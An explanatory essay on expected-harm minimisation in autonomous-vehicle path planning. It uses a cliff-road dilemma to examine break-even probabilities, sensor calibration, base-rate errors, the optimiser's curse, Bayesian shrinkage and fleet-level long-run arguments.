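# Expected-harm reasoning in autonomous vehicles: why it can recommend ruinous actions in a single decision, and how designers guard against it

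## Expected harm and the case against minimising it in one decision

Expected-harm reasoning compares actions with uncertain results by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding up the products for each action. Engineers build versions of this calculation into autonomous vehicles to select a path through traffic. The results are mostly sensible in everyday driving, but in a rare emergency the method can recommend a manoeuvre that will very probably kill the passenger, because there is a small chance that a larger group is in danger. Critics take such recommendations as a reason to reject the method, or at least to restrict it.

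### How a car picks its path

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the conventional design as a chain of five stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects in the data, such as a cyclist, a kerb or a stopped van. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Planning concerns ethics most directly. Many times a second, the planner generates possible paths, scores each one with a formula called the cost function, and passes on the path with the lowest score. Collision risk is one term in that formula, along with others such as delay and discomfort.

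Newer systems blur the stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces a move from separate modules to learned systems that developers train around the final driving behaviour. Tesla replaced its old code with such a system partly because its engineers had found that codifying human values was "really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Learned systems can still score possible paths. The end-to-end planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) assigns a learned cost to each path the car could physically follow. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, which a separate layer then checks. Whichever design a company uses,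 someone has to decide how much weight to give a possible collision, either in a formula or through training.

### The sum and its attractions

For an action *a* with possible bad outcomes 1 to n, expected harm is

H(a) = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i if the car takes action *a*, and sᵢ is the severity of that outcome. If severity means deaths, H(a) is the expected number of deaths. A 0.01% chance of a reactor meltdown that would kill 10,000 people comes to one expected death, to borrow an illustration from Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Naive harm minimisation is the policy of always choosing the action with the lowest H(a), with no other rule and no check on the estimates.

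Naive harm minimisation is a special case of expected utility maximisation, a standard idea in decision theory that *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) formulates for cars. An action's score is the sum of the values of its outcomes in each way the world might be, weighted by the car's degree of belief that the world is that way. The best action has the highest score. Keeling's version leaves open what counts as valuable, so an outcome in which the car kills a pedestrian can rank below one in which it merely lets a pedestrian die. Naive harm minimisation measures value only by harm, so it scores these two outcomes the same because each contains one death.

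Goodall proposed risk management, of which this sum is the core, as a better frame for the ethics of driving than the trolley problem. In that thought experiment, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone steers it on to a track where it will kill one. Commentators had replaced the tram with an autonomous car. Goodall objected that the puzzle offers two options with known results, while a car has many options, all with uncertain results. Its software might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian ahead on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. The trolley problem doesn't help decide whether the car should change lanes, but a sum of probabilities and severities at least gives an answer.

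The same calculation also applies outside emergencies. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the sensors a better view, at a small risk of hitting something in the blind spot. The patent's method assigns each bad event a magnitude and a probability, then multiplies them. Interference with a right turn, for instance, has a magnitude of 50 and is certain if the car had planned to turn, so it adds a penalty of 50. The figures are illustrative, but they show how one calculation can include both an inconvenience and a crash. It can also include following distance and position within the lane. These choices are not what people would call dilemmas, but they shift risk from one person to another on every trip. Goodall adds that investigators can trace the arithmetic after a crash.

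Recent simulations lend the idea some support in everyday traffic. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as expected collision severity and compare two planners across 683 scenarios of merging, turning and motorway driving. One minimised the risk to its own car, and the other balanced the risks to everybody. The balancing planner accepted 7.5 to 8.7% more risk for its own car and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Minimising the sum of harms should produce this kind of trade-off, where a small increase in the car's risk brings a larger reduction for others, and few people would object to it at this scale.

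### The cliff-road case

People object to minimising expected harm when it means sacrificing a life. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in a New Yorker essay quoted in The Week's *Can computer programmers account for morality?*, imagined a car travelling over a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children crosses its path. The best-known version of the dilemma is the philosopher Jason Millar's "tunnel problem", set out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A child trips in the middle of a single-lane mountain road, just before a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar was mainly concerned with who should choose, and argued that this is an end-of-life decision for the occupant, so a designer who settles it in advance resembles a doctor who imposes treatment without consent.

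Both deaths in the tunnel problem are certain. The cliff-road case keeps the mountain road, borrows Marcus's forty people and takes the certainty away. A car with one occupant is travelling beside a steep drop. Its software puts a 3% probability on there being 40 people on the road ahead, all of whom the car would kill. Leaving the road has a 90% chance of killing the occupant. The case excludes braking by stipulation, which is a large concession, since Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response. Two options remain:

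- Stay on the road: 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 expected deaths.
- Leave the road: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 expected deaths.

A car that naively minimises expected harm drives over the edge. If the 3% estimate is accurate, the road was clear in 97 of every 100 such events.

The general condition takes two lines. Let p be the chance that N people are ahead, and q the chance that leaving the road kills the k occupants. Staying costs pN expected deaths and leaving costs qk, so leaving scores better whenever pN is greater than qk, that is, whenever

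p > qk / N

With q at 90%, one occupant and 40 people, the break-even probability is 0.9 / 40, or 2.25%.

| People who may be ahead (N) | Break-even probability, one occupant, q = 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 40 | 2.25% |
| 400 | 0.225% |

Most of the problems with this condition come from two features. First, however small the probability, a large enough number of possible victims outweighs the occupant. Second, a small change in the probability can reverse the decision. At 2% instead of 3%, staying on the road leads to 0.8 expected deaths, so the car stays. The occupant's life therefore depends on a single percentage point, in a range where false alarms (detections of hazards that are not there) and poor calibration (a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) could easily account for the difference.

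The case also assumes an unusually deadly collision. N is the number of deaths to expect if the people are there, and a car that runs into forty pedestrians will rarely kill all forty. If N were five, staying on the road would mean 0.15 expected deaths, and the expected-harm calculation would favour staying by a wide margin. The alarming result requires something like a full bus that the impact would push over the edge.

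### What kind of argument this is

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that accepts a rule for the sake of discussion, derives a verdict that people find unacceptable, and rejects the rule on that ground. Three statements are in play:

1. A car should always take the action with the lowest expected harm.
2. In the cliff-road case, leaving the road has the lowest expected harm.
3. In the cliff-road case, the car should not leave the road.

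They cannot all be true, and the critic gives up the first.

The third claim seems so plausible because the original case pairs a near-certain death with thin evidence. The occupant faces a 90% chance of dying, and each person who may be ahead faces 3%. When the risks are summed, enough people at 3% outweigh one person at 90%, despite the thirtyfold difference in individual risk. The fact that the occupant usually dies for nothing cannot alone explain the claim's plausibility. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2015) points out that a choice should be judged by the risks at the time, whatever happens afterwards: a friend who recommends flying from Egypt to South Africa because it is safer than the boat has given good advice even if the plane crashes. Nor can the explanation be that a car must never sacrifice its occupant. If p were 100%, staying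 would mean 40 expected deaths, against 0.9 for the cliff, and many people would then accept the cliff or at least stop calling it absurd.

Anyone who rejects the verdict still has to explain where the reasoning failed. The fault may lie in the estimate, if no sensor can support a figure of 3%. It may lie in the rule itself, which would be wrong even with perfect probabilities if deaths and chances of death do not add up in the way it assumes. Or it may lie in the single-decision view, which judges the choice as one event for the people in it. The fleet view instead treats the choice as one of many like it, made by all cars with the same software. On that view, 100 such events kill 90 people if the cars leave the road and 120 if they stay, and the verdict starts to look defensible. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right view depends on whether the car acts for its user or for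 those who design and regulate it. The diagnosis matters in practice because better sensors would fix a bad estimate but not a bad rule.

### Who defends the bare rule

Hardly anyone defends minimising expected harm in the form that the cliff-road case challenges. Perhaps the nearest thing in engineering is the planner in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), which defines risk as collision probability times harm and selects the trajectory with the least risk. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022) describes the utilitarian position as minimising the total harm from accidents, and reports that most research on decision-making has adopted it. In law, *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* favours programming that gives as many people as possible a chance to be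 spared. These sources state a general aim, and none of them considers a 3% chance of forty deaths. The philosopher Roger Crisp does accept sacrificing the occupant. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, he holds that, other things equal, cars should kill their users rather than an innocent person in the way, but in that case the child is certain to be there.

More often the sum is one term among several. Geisslinger and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, call choosing the path with the lowest overall risk the "Bayes principle" and say that most road users prefer it. They then add a term for equality between people and another against the worst possible harm, because a low total can include a very high risk to one person. Regulators use the value of a statistical life to rank safety measures, but Goodall warns against applying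 it where a particular death is fairly certain, and suggests letting the weight of a life rise faster than the probability of losing it. Squaring the probabilities is a simple way to do this, and it reverses the result in the cliff-road case, since 40 × 0.03² is 0.036, compared with 0.81 for leaving the road.

Philosophers tend to state the bare rule in order to argue against it. Keeling, for example, criticises a remark by the researchers Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling takes this to mean that only harm affects whether a car acts rightly, and refutes that claim. This reading seems harsh, since the remark is about a *main safety goal*.

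Deployed cars also rely on more than a sum of expected harms. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. A path over a cliff would presumably fail that check, whatever its score. The objection therefore applies to a simplified policy, which a designer comes close to by writing the risk term into the cost function and adding no other safeguards.

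### Whether a case that never happens can count

Many engineers would dismiss trolley-style dilemmas altogether. David Twohig, a former Waymo manager, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that the trolley problem occupies philosophers and journalists but engineers do not discuss it. Twohig says designers build the car never to get into such a position and never to react too late, and Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the truck maker's self-driving arm, agrees. Brad Templeton, who was at Google's car project in its early years, calls applying the trolley problem to cars a "dangerous misapplication" in Brad Ideas' *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019), and sees no use for it in designing software. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*,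 would rather study everyday conflicts, such as when a car may bend a traffic rule. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), by contrast, treats every junction with an imminent collision as some form of trolley problem, which overlooks how often a car can stop.

Twohig's position is hard to fault as a design goal, because a car that slows down before a blind bend never faces the choice at the cliff. But it goes too far as a description of what happens on the road. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) recounts that a Waymo vehicle struck a child in January 2026, and *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (Reason, 2026) says that the child was not injured. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that even the most reliable systems will have some collisions, because cars share the road with people and animals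 whose behaviour is difficult to predict. Neither account of the Waymo collision suggests that the car had to choose between victims, so the incident is evidence against "never too late" but not against "never has to choose".

Roff (2018) makes a subtler version of the dismissal in *The folly of trolleys*. Roff argues that cars make a long sequence of decisions over probability distributions, rather than one decision with known results, and that the moral questions lie in the value functions engineers give them to optimise. This is a good argument against the tunnel problem. It is much weaker against the cliff-road case, which consists of a probability and a value function that counts deaths, although that case does include only the last decision in the sequence and ignores every earlier chance to slow down.

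Keeling argues that trolley cases are relevant even if cars will never meet one. The conclusion that they are irrelevant needs a further premise, that a case matters only if cars will encounter it, and Keeling thinks that premise is false. No real gas consists of particles that have no size and lose no energy when they collide, yet chemists can learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Idealised moral cases work similarly, by isolating one feature of an act to see whether it makes a difference. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist will die and the crowd will be unharmed. If only harm counts, the car must kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this demands too much, and infers that the difference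 between doing harm and allowing it also counts.

The inference is sound for anyone who shares the intuition, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Keeling separates a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows when acting. He concedes that cars could not run the collision algorithms that some philosophers have built from trolley cases. Idealised cases test criteria of rightness, whereas naive harm minimisation is a decision procedure. It could be false as a moral theory and still be a good way to drive, provided that the situations in which it fails do not come up. For software, it is therefore fair for engineers to ask how often those situations occur.

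The break-even condition answers this, because it does not depend on the presence of a cliff or a crowd. Suppose that a hard swerve has a 1% chance of seriously injuring the occupant, and that the planner assigns a 2% probability to a faint shape at the roadside being a person whom the car would otherwise seriously injure. The car swerves because 2% is greater than 1%, even though nobody is there in 98 of 100 such cases. Faint shapes are common on roads, and the planner repeats the comparison many times a second.

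## Why the car's probabilities are weakest where they matter most

The cliff-road case assumes a probability of 3%, and the case of the faint shape at the roadside assumes 2%. A real car has to estimate such probabilities from camera and lidar data, and its estimates are least reliable for events that are rare, deadly and unlike most of the software's training data. In the cliff-road case, the break-even probability is 2.25%, so the margin for error is 0.75 percentage points.

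### Rare hazards and common false alarms

Suppose a group of people stands in the road in one scene out of every million. A detector notices 99% of such groups and raises a false alarm in one empty scene out of every 10,000. Both figures would look excellent in a test report. But 100 million scenes contain only 100 groups, of which the detector finds 99, and they also produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore genuine in 99 cases out of roughly 10,100:

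P(people | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm from a "99% accurate" detector has about a 1% chance of being correct, because the groups it detects are rare. If a designer overlooks this and treats the alarm as 99% certain, the car calculates 39.6 expected deaths from staying on the road. The correct figure is 0.39, which is low enough that the car stays on the road.

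The same alarm would be genuine 99% of the time outside a school, where a group might be in the road in one scene out of 100. So the car needs a fairly exact base rate (the frequency of the hazard before any detection) for the kind of road it is on. For rare hazards, the probability after an alarm is almost proportional to the base rate, so a base rate that is a quarter too high turns a true 2.4% into a stated 3%. Estimating a frequency with a standard error of a quarter of its value takes about 16 observed cases, or about 16 million scenes from comparable roads if a group appears once per million scenes.

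A second detector would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first one's. Each alarm multiplies the odds that people are there by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. One alarm raises the odds from one in a million to about 1 to 100, and a second, independent alarm raises them to 98 to 1. That result is a best case, because fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and two networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, report that researchers have yet to establish how redundant models and correlated data affect safety.

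### Thirty-six thousand checks an hour

A planner that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trigger, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000 ≈ 3.5%

Someone who rides for an hour a day would go through about 13 of them a year.

Checks a tenth of a second apart are not independent, however, because a reflection that resembles a person in one frame will usually resemble a person in the next. If every false trigger lasts for ten frames and the rate per frame is unchanged, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.36% an hour. But these rarer false alarms are harder to filter out. If frames were independent, requiring three triggers in a row would eliminate almost all false alarms, since the chance of three together is one in 10^18. The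 same rule would filter out almost none of the errors that last a full second.

This is why error rates for single frames are a poor measure of danger. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the system misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several successive frames, it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and the car turns when it should wait. Duration also matters when the system misses an object. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

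*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates how long a false alarm must last for needless hard braking at 130 km/h to cause a serious rear-end collision, and concludes that on motorways false alarms matter less than misses. That seems right for braking, because the car can stop braking as soon as the false alarm ends. But on the cliff road, even a brief false alarm may last long enough to cause a disaster, because once the car has gone over the edge, new sensor data can't help it recover.

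Testing can't easily show how often this would happen. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event and compares warning systems at rates between one false event every 30 seconds and one every two minutes. A deployed car would need a rate closer to one false event an hour, which the benchmark's 50 minutes of driving are too short to measure. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.36% an hour, false alarms would be about 280 hours apart, and only a tiny share of them would happen beside a cliff.

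### The lowest estimate tends to be too low

When a planner picks the path with the lowest estimated harm, that estimate is usually too low, even if the planner's estimates are right on average. This is because the planner is more likely to pick a path if it has underestimated that path's harm. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general.

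If three paths each have a true expected harm of 1.0, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest estimate averages about 0.75. This is because the lowest of three such draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean (1.0 − 0.85 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75). A planner that chooses the path with the lowest estimate therefore underestimates that path's expected harm by about a quarter on average. With 100 equally harmful paths, the lowest estimate would average about 0.25, but the effect would be smaller in a real planner because neighbouring paths share most of their errors.

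The bias shrinks when the paths' true harms differ, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in the simulation for their original article and found that when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. For the three paths, that spacing is 0.3, and the chosen path's estimate is still about 0.16 too low on average. The curse is therefore worst when options are nearly tied, and the cliff-road case, at 1.2 against 0.9, is close to a tie.

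A related bias affects the 3% itself. Suppose the true probability that people are ahead is always 2%, so the car should stay, and the software's estimates scatter around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 31% of them will exceed the 2.25% break-even and send the car over the edge. Those estimates average 2.57%, which would mean 1.03 expected deaths for staying when the true figure is 0.8. Although the software's estimates are right on average, every one that sends the car over the edge is too high. Statisticians have found the same pattern in published research. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that an unbiased estimate becomes exaggerated when people look only at results that pass a threshold.

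The way a planner selects actions can also endanger people on the road. Many planners estimate risk by sampling a limited number of possible futures, and 20 samples will miss an event of 3% probability 54% of the time. In the simulated encounters with pedestrians in *RAP* (2022), a planner with few samples underestimated the collision risk and prioritised keeping its speed over safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome and so favours actions about which its model is too optimistic.

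### How good the probabilities are in practice

Researchers have paid less attention to calibration than to accuracy. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* finds that systems which predict the movements of other road users often overestimate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or complex ones. Emergencies are often novel or complex, so these systems are likely to underestimate their uncertainty in them.

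*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements of detectors. It tests one camera-based and one lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings, and on versions of those recordings with ten kinds of corruption, such as snow, at three levels of severity. It measures the average gap between the confidence a detector assigns to its detections and the share of those detections that are correct. It also tests recalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores after training to match observed frequencies in held-back data.

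| Average calibration error, in percentage points | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard recalibration, by object class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Recalibration that allows for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Without recalibration, the detectors were overconfident. Standard recalibration helped a lot on normal data, but it applies the same correction to every input, so when the data changed, the error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. The new method in the last row lowers confidence for inputs that differ from the training data, but improves the results only slightly. Even the smallest error in the table, 1.8 points, is more than twice the margin in the cliff-road case.

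These averages don't measure the error of a 3% estimate, however, because Beemelmanns and colleagues left out detections with a confidence below 5%. That cutoff is sensible for a general benchmark, but it excludes the whole range in which the cliff-road decision falls. To tell a true 3% from a true 2.25% with reasonable confidence, engineers would need about 2,000 comparable situations in which the software estimated 3%. Nobody has that much data for crowds on mountain roads, so engineers have to extrapolate.

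Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, tested their system's predicted collision risks, including the low ones, in simulated towns not used in training. For each of 5,962 frames, they projected 15 paths at constant speed and compared the predicted risk with the share of paths that hit something. The system overestimated risk in the middle range, where a predicted 35% corresponded to an actual 24%, and 75% to 57%. It underestimated risk at the low end. With the car's own sensors alone, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero ended in a collision. Adding detections from roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%. The simulated road users followed recorded tracks and couldn't get out of the way, so real traffic would probably produce fewer collisions. Still, an error of several percentage points at a predicted risk of zero is very large for a decision that depends on a probability of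 2.25%.

The direction of that error is a problem for critics of expected-harm reasoning. A small probability of disaster sometimes reflects a real person whom the sensors have barely picked up, but these critics tend to assume it is a false alarm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work with similar findings, including a detector whose errors were mainly missed objects when researchers tested it on a different dataset from the one used to train it. It also notes that recalibration can repair confidence scores in fog, but the fog still degrades the detector's ability to locate objects. Recalibration only improves the scores of objects the car has detected, so it doesn't help with people the car has missed.

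Exaggerating uncertainty can also be dangerous. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, drove a small simulated robot through a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately distorted its uncertainty about its own position and their movements. In the densest crowd, overconfident predictions of the pedestrians' movements gave an average collision risk below 0.1%, but the robot was in contact with someone in about 5% of time steps. Exaggerating only the uncertainty about the pedestrians slowed the robot, but it reached its goal in 95% of runs. When both uncertainties were exaggerated, success fell to 67% and the robot sped up. The probability had spread over so wide an area that the risk at any one spot looked small. The same arithmetic would apply to a car.

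Better calibration seems to improve planning. In tests on recorded pedestrian scenes, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often when the predictors' confidence closely matched their actual accuracy, though the routes were somewhat longer. Modest improvements in calibration brought no noticeable benefit.

### Errors in severity multiply errors in probability

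Each term of expected harm multiplies a probability by a harm, so errors in the two estimates compound. If the car overstates both the probability and the number of victims by 30%, it overstates expected harm by 69%. On the cliff road, much smaller errors can change the decision. If the true probability is 2.6% and there are 34 people instead of 40, staying leads to 0.88 expected deaths and the calculation favors staying, though neither estimate was off by more than about a sixth.

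Severity is hard to estimate even when the car has detected an object. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes severity as depending on both vehicles' speeds, their relative direction and the parts that collide, so frontal and side impacts need different severity functions. The paper's worked example uses kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. With such a measure, overestimating speed by 10% overstates severity by 21%.

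The two errors may also have a common cause. Suppose a distant blur is equally likely to be something with a 5% chance of killing 70 people or something with a 1% chance of killing ten. The average probability is 3% and the average toll is 40, which gives the familiar 1.2 expected deaths. But the expected deaths for the two possibilities are 3.5 and 0.1, which average 1.8. Tolksdorf and colleagues avoid this mistake by multiplying severity and probability for each possible situation before adding up the results. A planner that receives one probability and one severity from separate modules can't do this. Multiplying the averages understates the danger to the people ahead in this example, and would exaggerate it in others.

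*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) compares safety standards, including UL 4600, which calls for both a probability and the confidence in it along the whole causal chain from hazard to harm. The sum of expected harms uses only the probability, so a 3% estimate based on ten thousand similar scenes counts the same as a 3% guess.

### Acting without usable probabilities

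If the numbers are this poor, one response is to stop relying on them. Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that ordinary consequentialism offers no guidance in an "inscrutable grave risk scenario", where at least one possible outcome is gravely harmful and nobody can work out how likely it is. Consequentialism holds that an action's moral status depends only on its consequences. To guide anyone, De Luca-Baratta says, it needs either reasonable probabilities or a reliable rule of thumb, and neither is available in such a scenario.

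De Luca-Baratta imagines a man on the roof of an abandoned building at three in the morning, in thick fog, wondering whether to throw a brick over the side. If the brick kills a passer-by, every consequentialist will say the act had terrible consequences, but the man could not have used their theory to decide beforehand whether to throw it. De Luca-Baratta admits that a simple rule against throwing bricks would cover this case, but he thinks new technologies will create situations for which no such rule exists.

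He proposes "risk consequentialism" for them, under which an agent who can't calculate should choose whatever seems least likely to lead to the worst possible outcome. Ordinary consequentialism replaces this rule once good evidence is available, and the rule does not apply if avoiding the worst outcome has side effects that are worse still.

De Luca-Baratta applies this to car designers, not to a car's decision in an emergency. The worst outcome he considers is that buyers reject autonomous vehicles and thousands of people die in crashes the technology would have prevented. He argues that designers should protect passengers "at all costs", because cars that might sacrifice their passengers seem more likely to put buyers off. He concedes that this claim about buyers is an educated guess.

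Applied to the car, the same rule gives the opposite answer. The worst outcome on the cliff road is forty deaths, and the action least likely to lead to it is leaving the road. Since the rule applies however small the chance is, the car would drive over the edge even if the probability of those deaths were one in a million. Under expected-harm reasoning, staying on the road would be better by a huge margin. The second caveat might block this, because the occupant's death is a serious side effect. But to decide whether one near-certain death outweighs a remote chance of forty, the car has to compare probabilities, and the rule was meant for situations where there are none to compare. De Luca-Baratta is right that a made-up number offers no guidance, but his replacement works only for someone who has already decided which disaster to worry about.

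### Correcting the estimate and keeping the rule

Defenders of expected-harm reasoning have a simpler answer, which is to fix the probability and leave the rule alone. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each new estimate with what was known beforehand. In the simplest version, with normally distributed errors,

corrected estimate = w × measured value + (1 − w) × base rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

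Here σ is the typical error of the measurement and τ is the spread of true values around the base rate. The noisier the measurement, the more the correction moves it towards the base rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The three paths are equally harmful, so τ is zero and therefore w is zero. All three estimates then become 1.0, which removes the optimiser's curse.

Shrinkage works as its supporters promise when the background knowledge is right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and looked only at those that passed a significance threshold. Their unadjusted results were too high, but after shrinkage they were right on average, whatever the threshold.

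Shrinkage easily reverses the recommendation in the cliff-road case. The base rate is close to zero, so the corrected probability is roughly w × 3%, which falls below the 2.25% break-even when w is less than 0.75, or when the measurement error exceeds about 58% of the true spread. The correction can be much larger if the software learned from unrepresentative data. Developers have good reason to add rare hazards to a training set, since a network can't learn to recognise hazards that are missing from it. Suppose groups in the road appeared in one training scene out of 1,000 but appear in one real scene out of a million. A raw 3% then corresponds to a true probability of about one in 32,000. Staying on the road would cause 0.0012 expected deaths, and the group would need to number about 29,000 people to justify going off the cliff.

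A good part of the absurdity in the original case comes from taking a raw score at face value, and the defender can fairly say that no careful user of the rule would do that. But the correction depends on the base rate, which is its weak point. In an article on online experiments at Meta, which predates the simulation study of the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior (the distribution assumed before the new evidence), and arguably more so where selection is involved. For crowds on mountain roads, the prior matters most and the data for it are thinnest. The prior may also be wrong on the day a landslide has stopped a coach round the bend and its passengers are standing in the road. A strong prior against a crowd would then make the car slow to accept what its sensors detect.

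Uncertainty about a probability is also not in itself a reason to disregard it. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%, the average is 3% and expected harm is still 1.2 deaths. Poor estimates justify a different decision only if they are wrong in a known direction, as happens when a designer neglects the base rate or looks only at alarms that crossed a threshold.

### If the 3% is accurate

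Suppose the software has made all these corrections and 3% is the true frequency. A calibrated system's probabilities must average out to the base rate, so if groups stand in the road in one scene per million, at most about one scene in 30,000 can have a probability of 3% or higher. Only a few of those scenes would be on a cliff road with no time to brake. But in those few, the car would still leave the road, because the expected harm of staying on it (1.2) would be greater than that of leaving it (0.9).

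The rule can still require the car to kill its occupant at lower probabilities if the crowd is larger. In the base-rate example, the alarm had a 0.98% chance of being true after correction, with no error left to remove. With 40 people at risk, that gives 0.39 expected deaths, and the car stays on course. With 100 people, it gives 0.98, and the car kills its occupant because of an alarm that is false about 99 times out of 100. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to object to the rule itself or the single-decision view, since the sensors are no longer to blame.

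## One decision or a hundred thousand

Once the probabilities are right, defenders of expected-harm reasoning usually appeal to the long run. If someone makes a great many independent choices and always takes the option with the lowest expected harm, good and bad luck will largely cancel out, and the total harm will almost certainly be lower than if they had regularly taken worse options. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes this as one of the two main defences of maximising expected utility. The other derives the rule from axioms, conditions that any rational set of preferences supposedly has to meet.

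### How long the long run has to be

Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) illustrates the long-run argument with an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, an average of 1.5 lives saved. Thoma thinks a human dispatcher could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But over 100 such independent choices, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

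A hundred repeats are enough here only because the gamble is so favourable. Thoma also considers a gamble with a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 people on average. After 100 of those choices, there is about a 46% chance that the gamble has saved fewer people than the certain option. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 repeats.

The argument for leaving the road in the cliff-road case also depends on a long run of events. Over a hundred such events, staying is expected to kill 120 people and leaving 90, but the deaths from staying would come in rare disasters of 40 each. There is a 42% chance that at most two of the hundred alarms are genuine, in which case staying would kill no more than 80 people and leaving would almost certainly kill more. It would take about 2,800 events, more than any fleet is likely to meet, before leaving was 99% certain to have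 been the better policy.

The defender can reply that the same emergency need not recur. A fleet also takes risks when it changes lanes, pulls out at junctions and passes cyclists, and luck averages out across these choices as long as they are independent and no single one dominates the total. This is correct, but it supports a general policy more than the verdict on the cliff road. If a fleet had ten cliff-road emergencies a year, an exception that kept its cars on the road would cause three more deaths a year on average, and someone who finds the sacrifice abhorrent might accept that.

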